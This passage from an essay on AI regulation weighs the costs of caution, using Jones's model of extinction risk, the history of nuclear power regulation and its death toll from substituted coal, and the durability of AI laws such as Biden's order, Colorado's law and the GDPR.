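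People can reasonably disagree with how Jones values lives. In his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. But poor people gain more well-being from extra income, so they have more reason than rich people to accept the gamble on AI. A safety policy that suits California may therefore be too cautious for people in poor countries, who would wait longer for the benefits.

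### Nuclear power and rules that last

Critics of caution can reply that a short delay may become a long one. A new agency gains staff and procedures, established companies get used to its rules, and few people campaign for a product they have never seen. The usual example is nuclear power, which Andreessen used in his manifesto.

The history of nuclear power gives this argument some support. American utilities ordered many reactors in the early 1970s, but they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered in the second half of the decade. Safety requirements had multiplied, sometimes forcing builders to change half-finished plants. Interest rates were also high, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

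*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that reactor construction costs rose much less in France than in the United States and fell in South Korea. France and South Korea both regulated reactors, but they also built the same designs repeatedly. Unstable and badly designed regulation probably helped make nuclear power unaffordable in the United States, but regulation alone did not make it so.

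Caution about nuclear power has also caused deaths. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power does per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident, because people used less heating in cold weather.

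Nuclear power shows that safety rules can last for decades and do more harm than the accidents people fear. It is a less useful guide to frontier AI. Regulators knew roughly how bad a reactor accident could be, and even the worst one would leave most of the world unharmed. The governments at Bletchley could not estimate a similar upper limit for the harm from AI. Coal was also killing people every year, so a decision against nuclear power did immediate harm. Delaying an AI model does that kind of harm only if the model would have saved lives in the meantime.

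AI rules have so far been easy to reverse, as Biden's order and Colorado's first law were. The GDPR has been more durable and has been in force for more than eight years. Legislators who worry that a law will become permanent can give it an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. But letting the law lapse would not undo a lead that another country had gained in the meantime.
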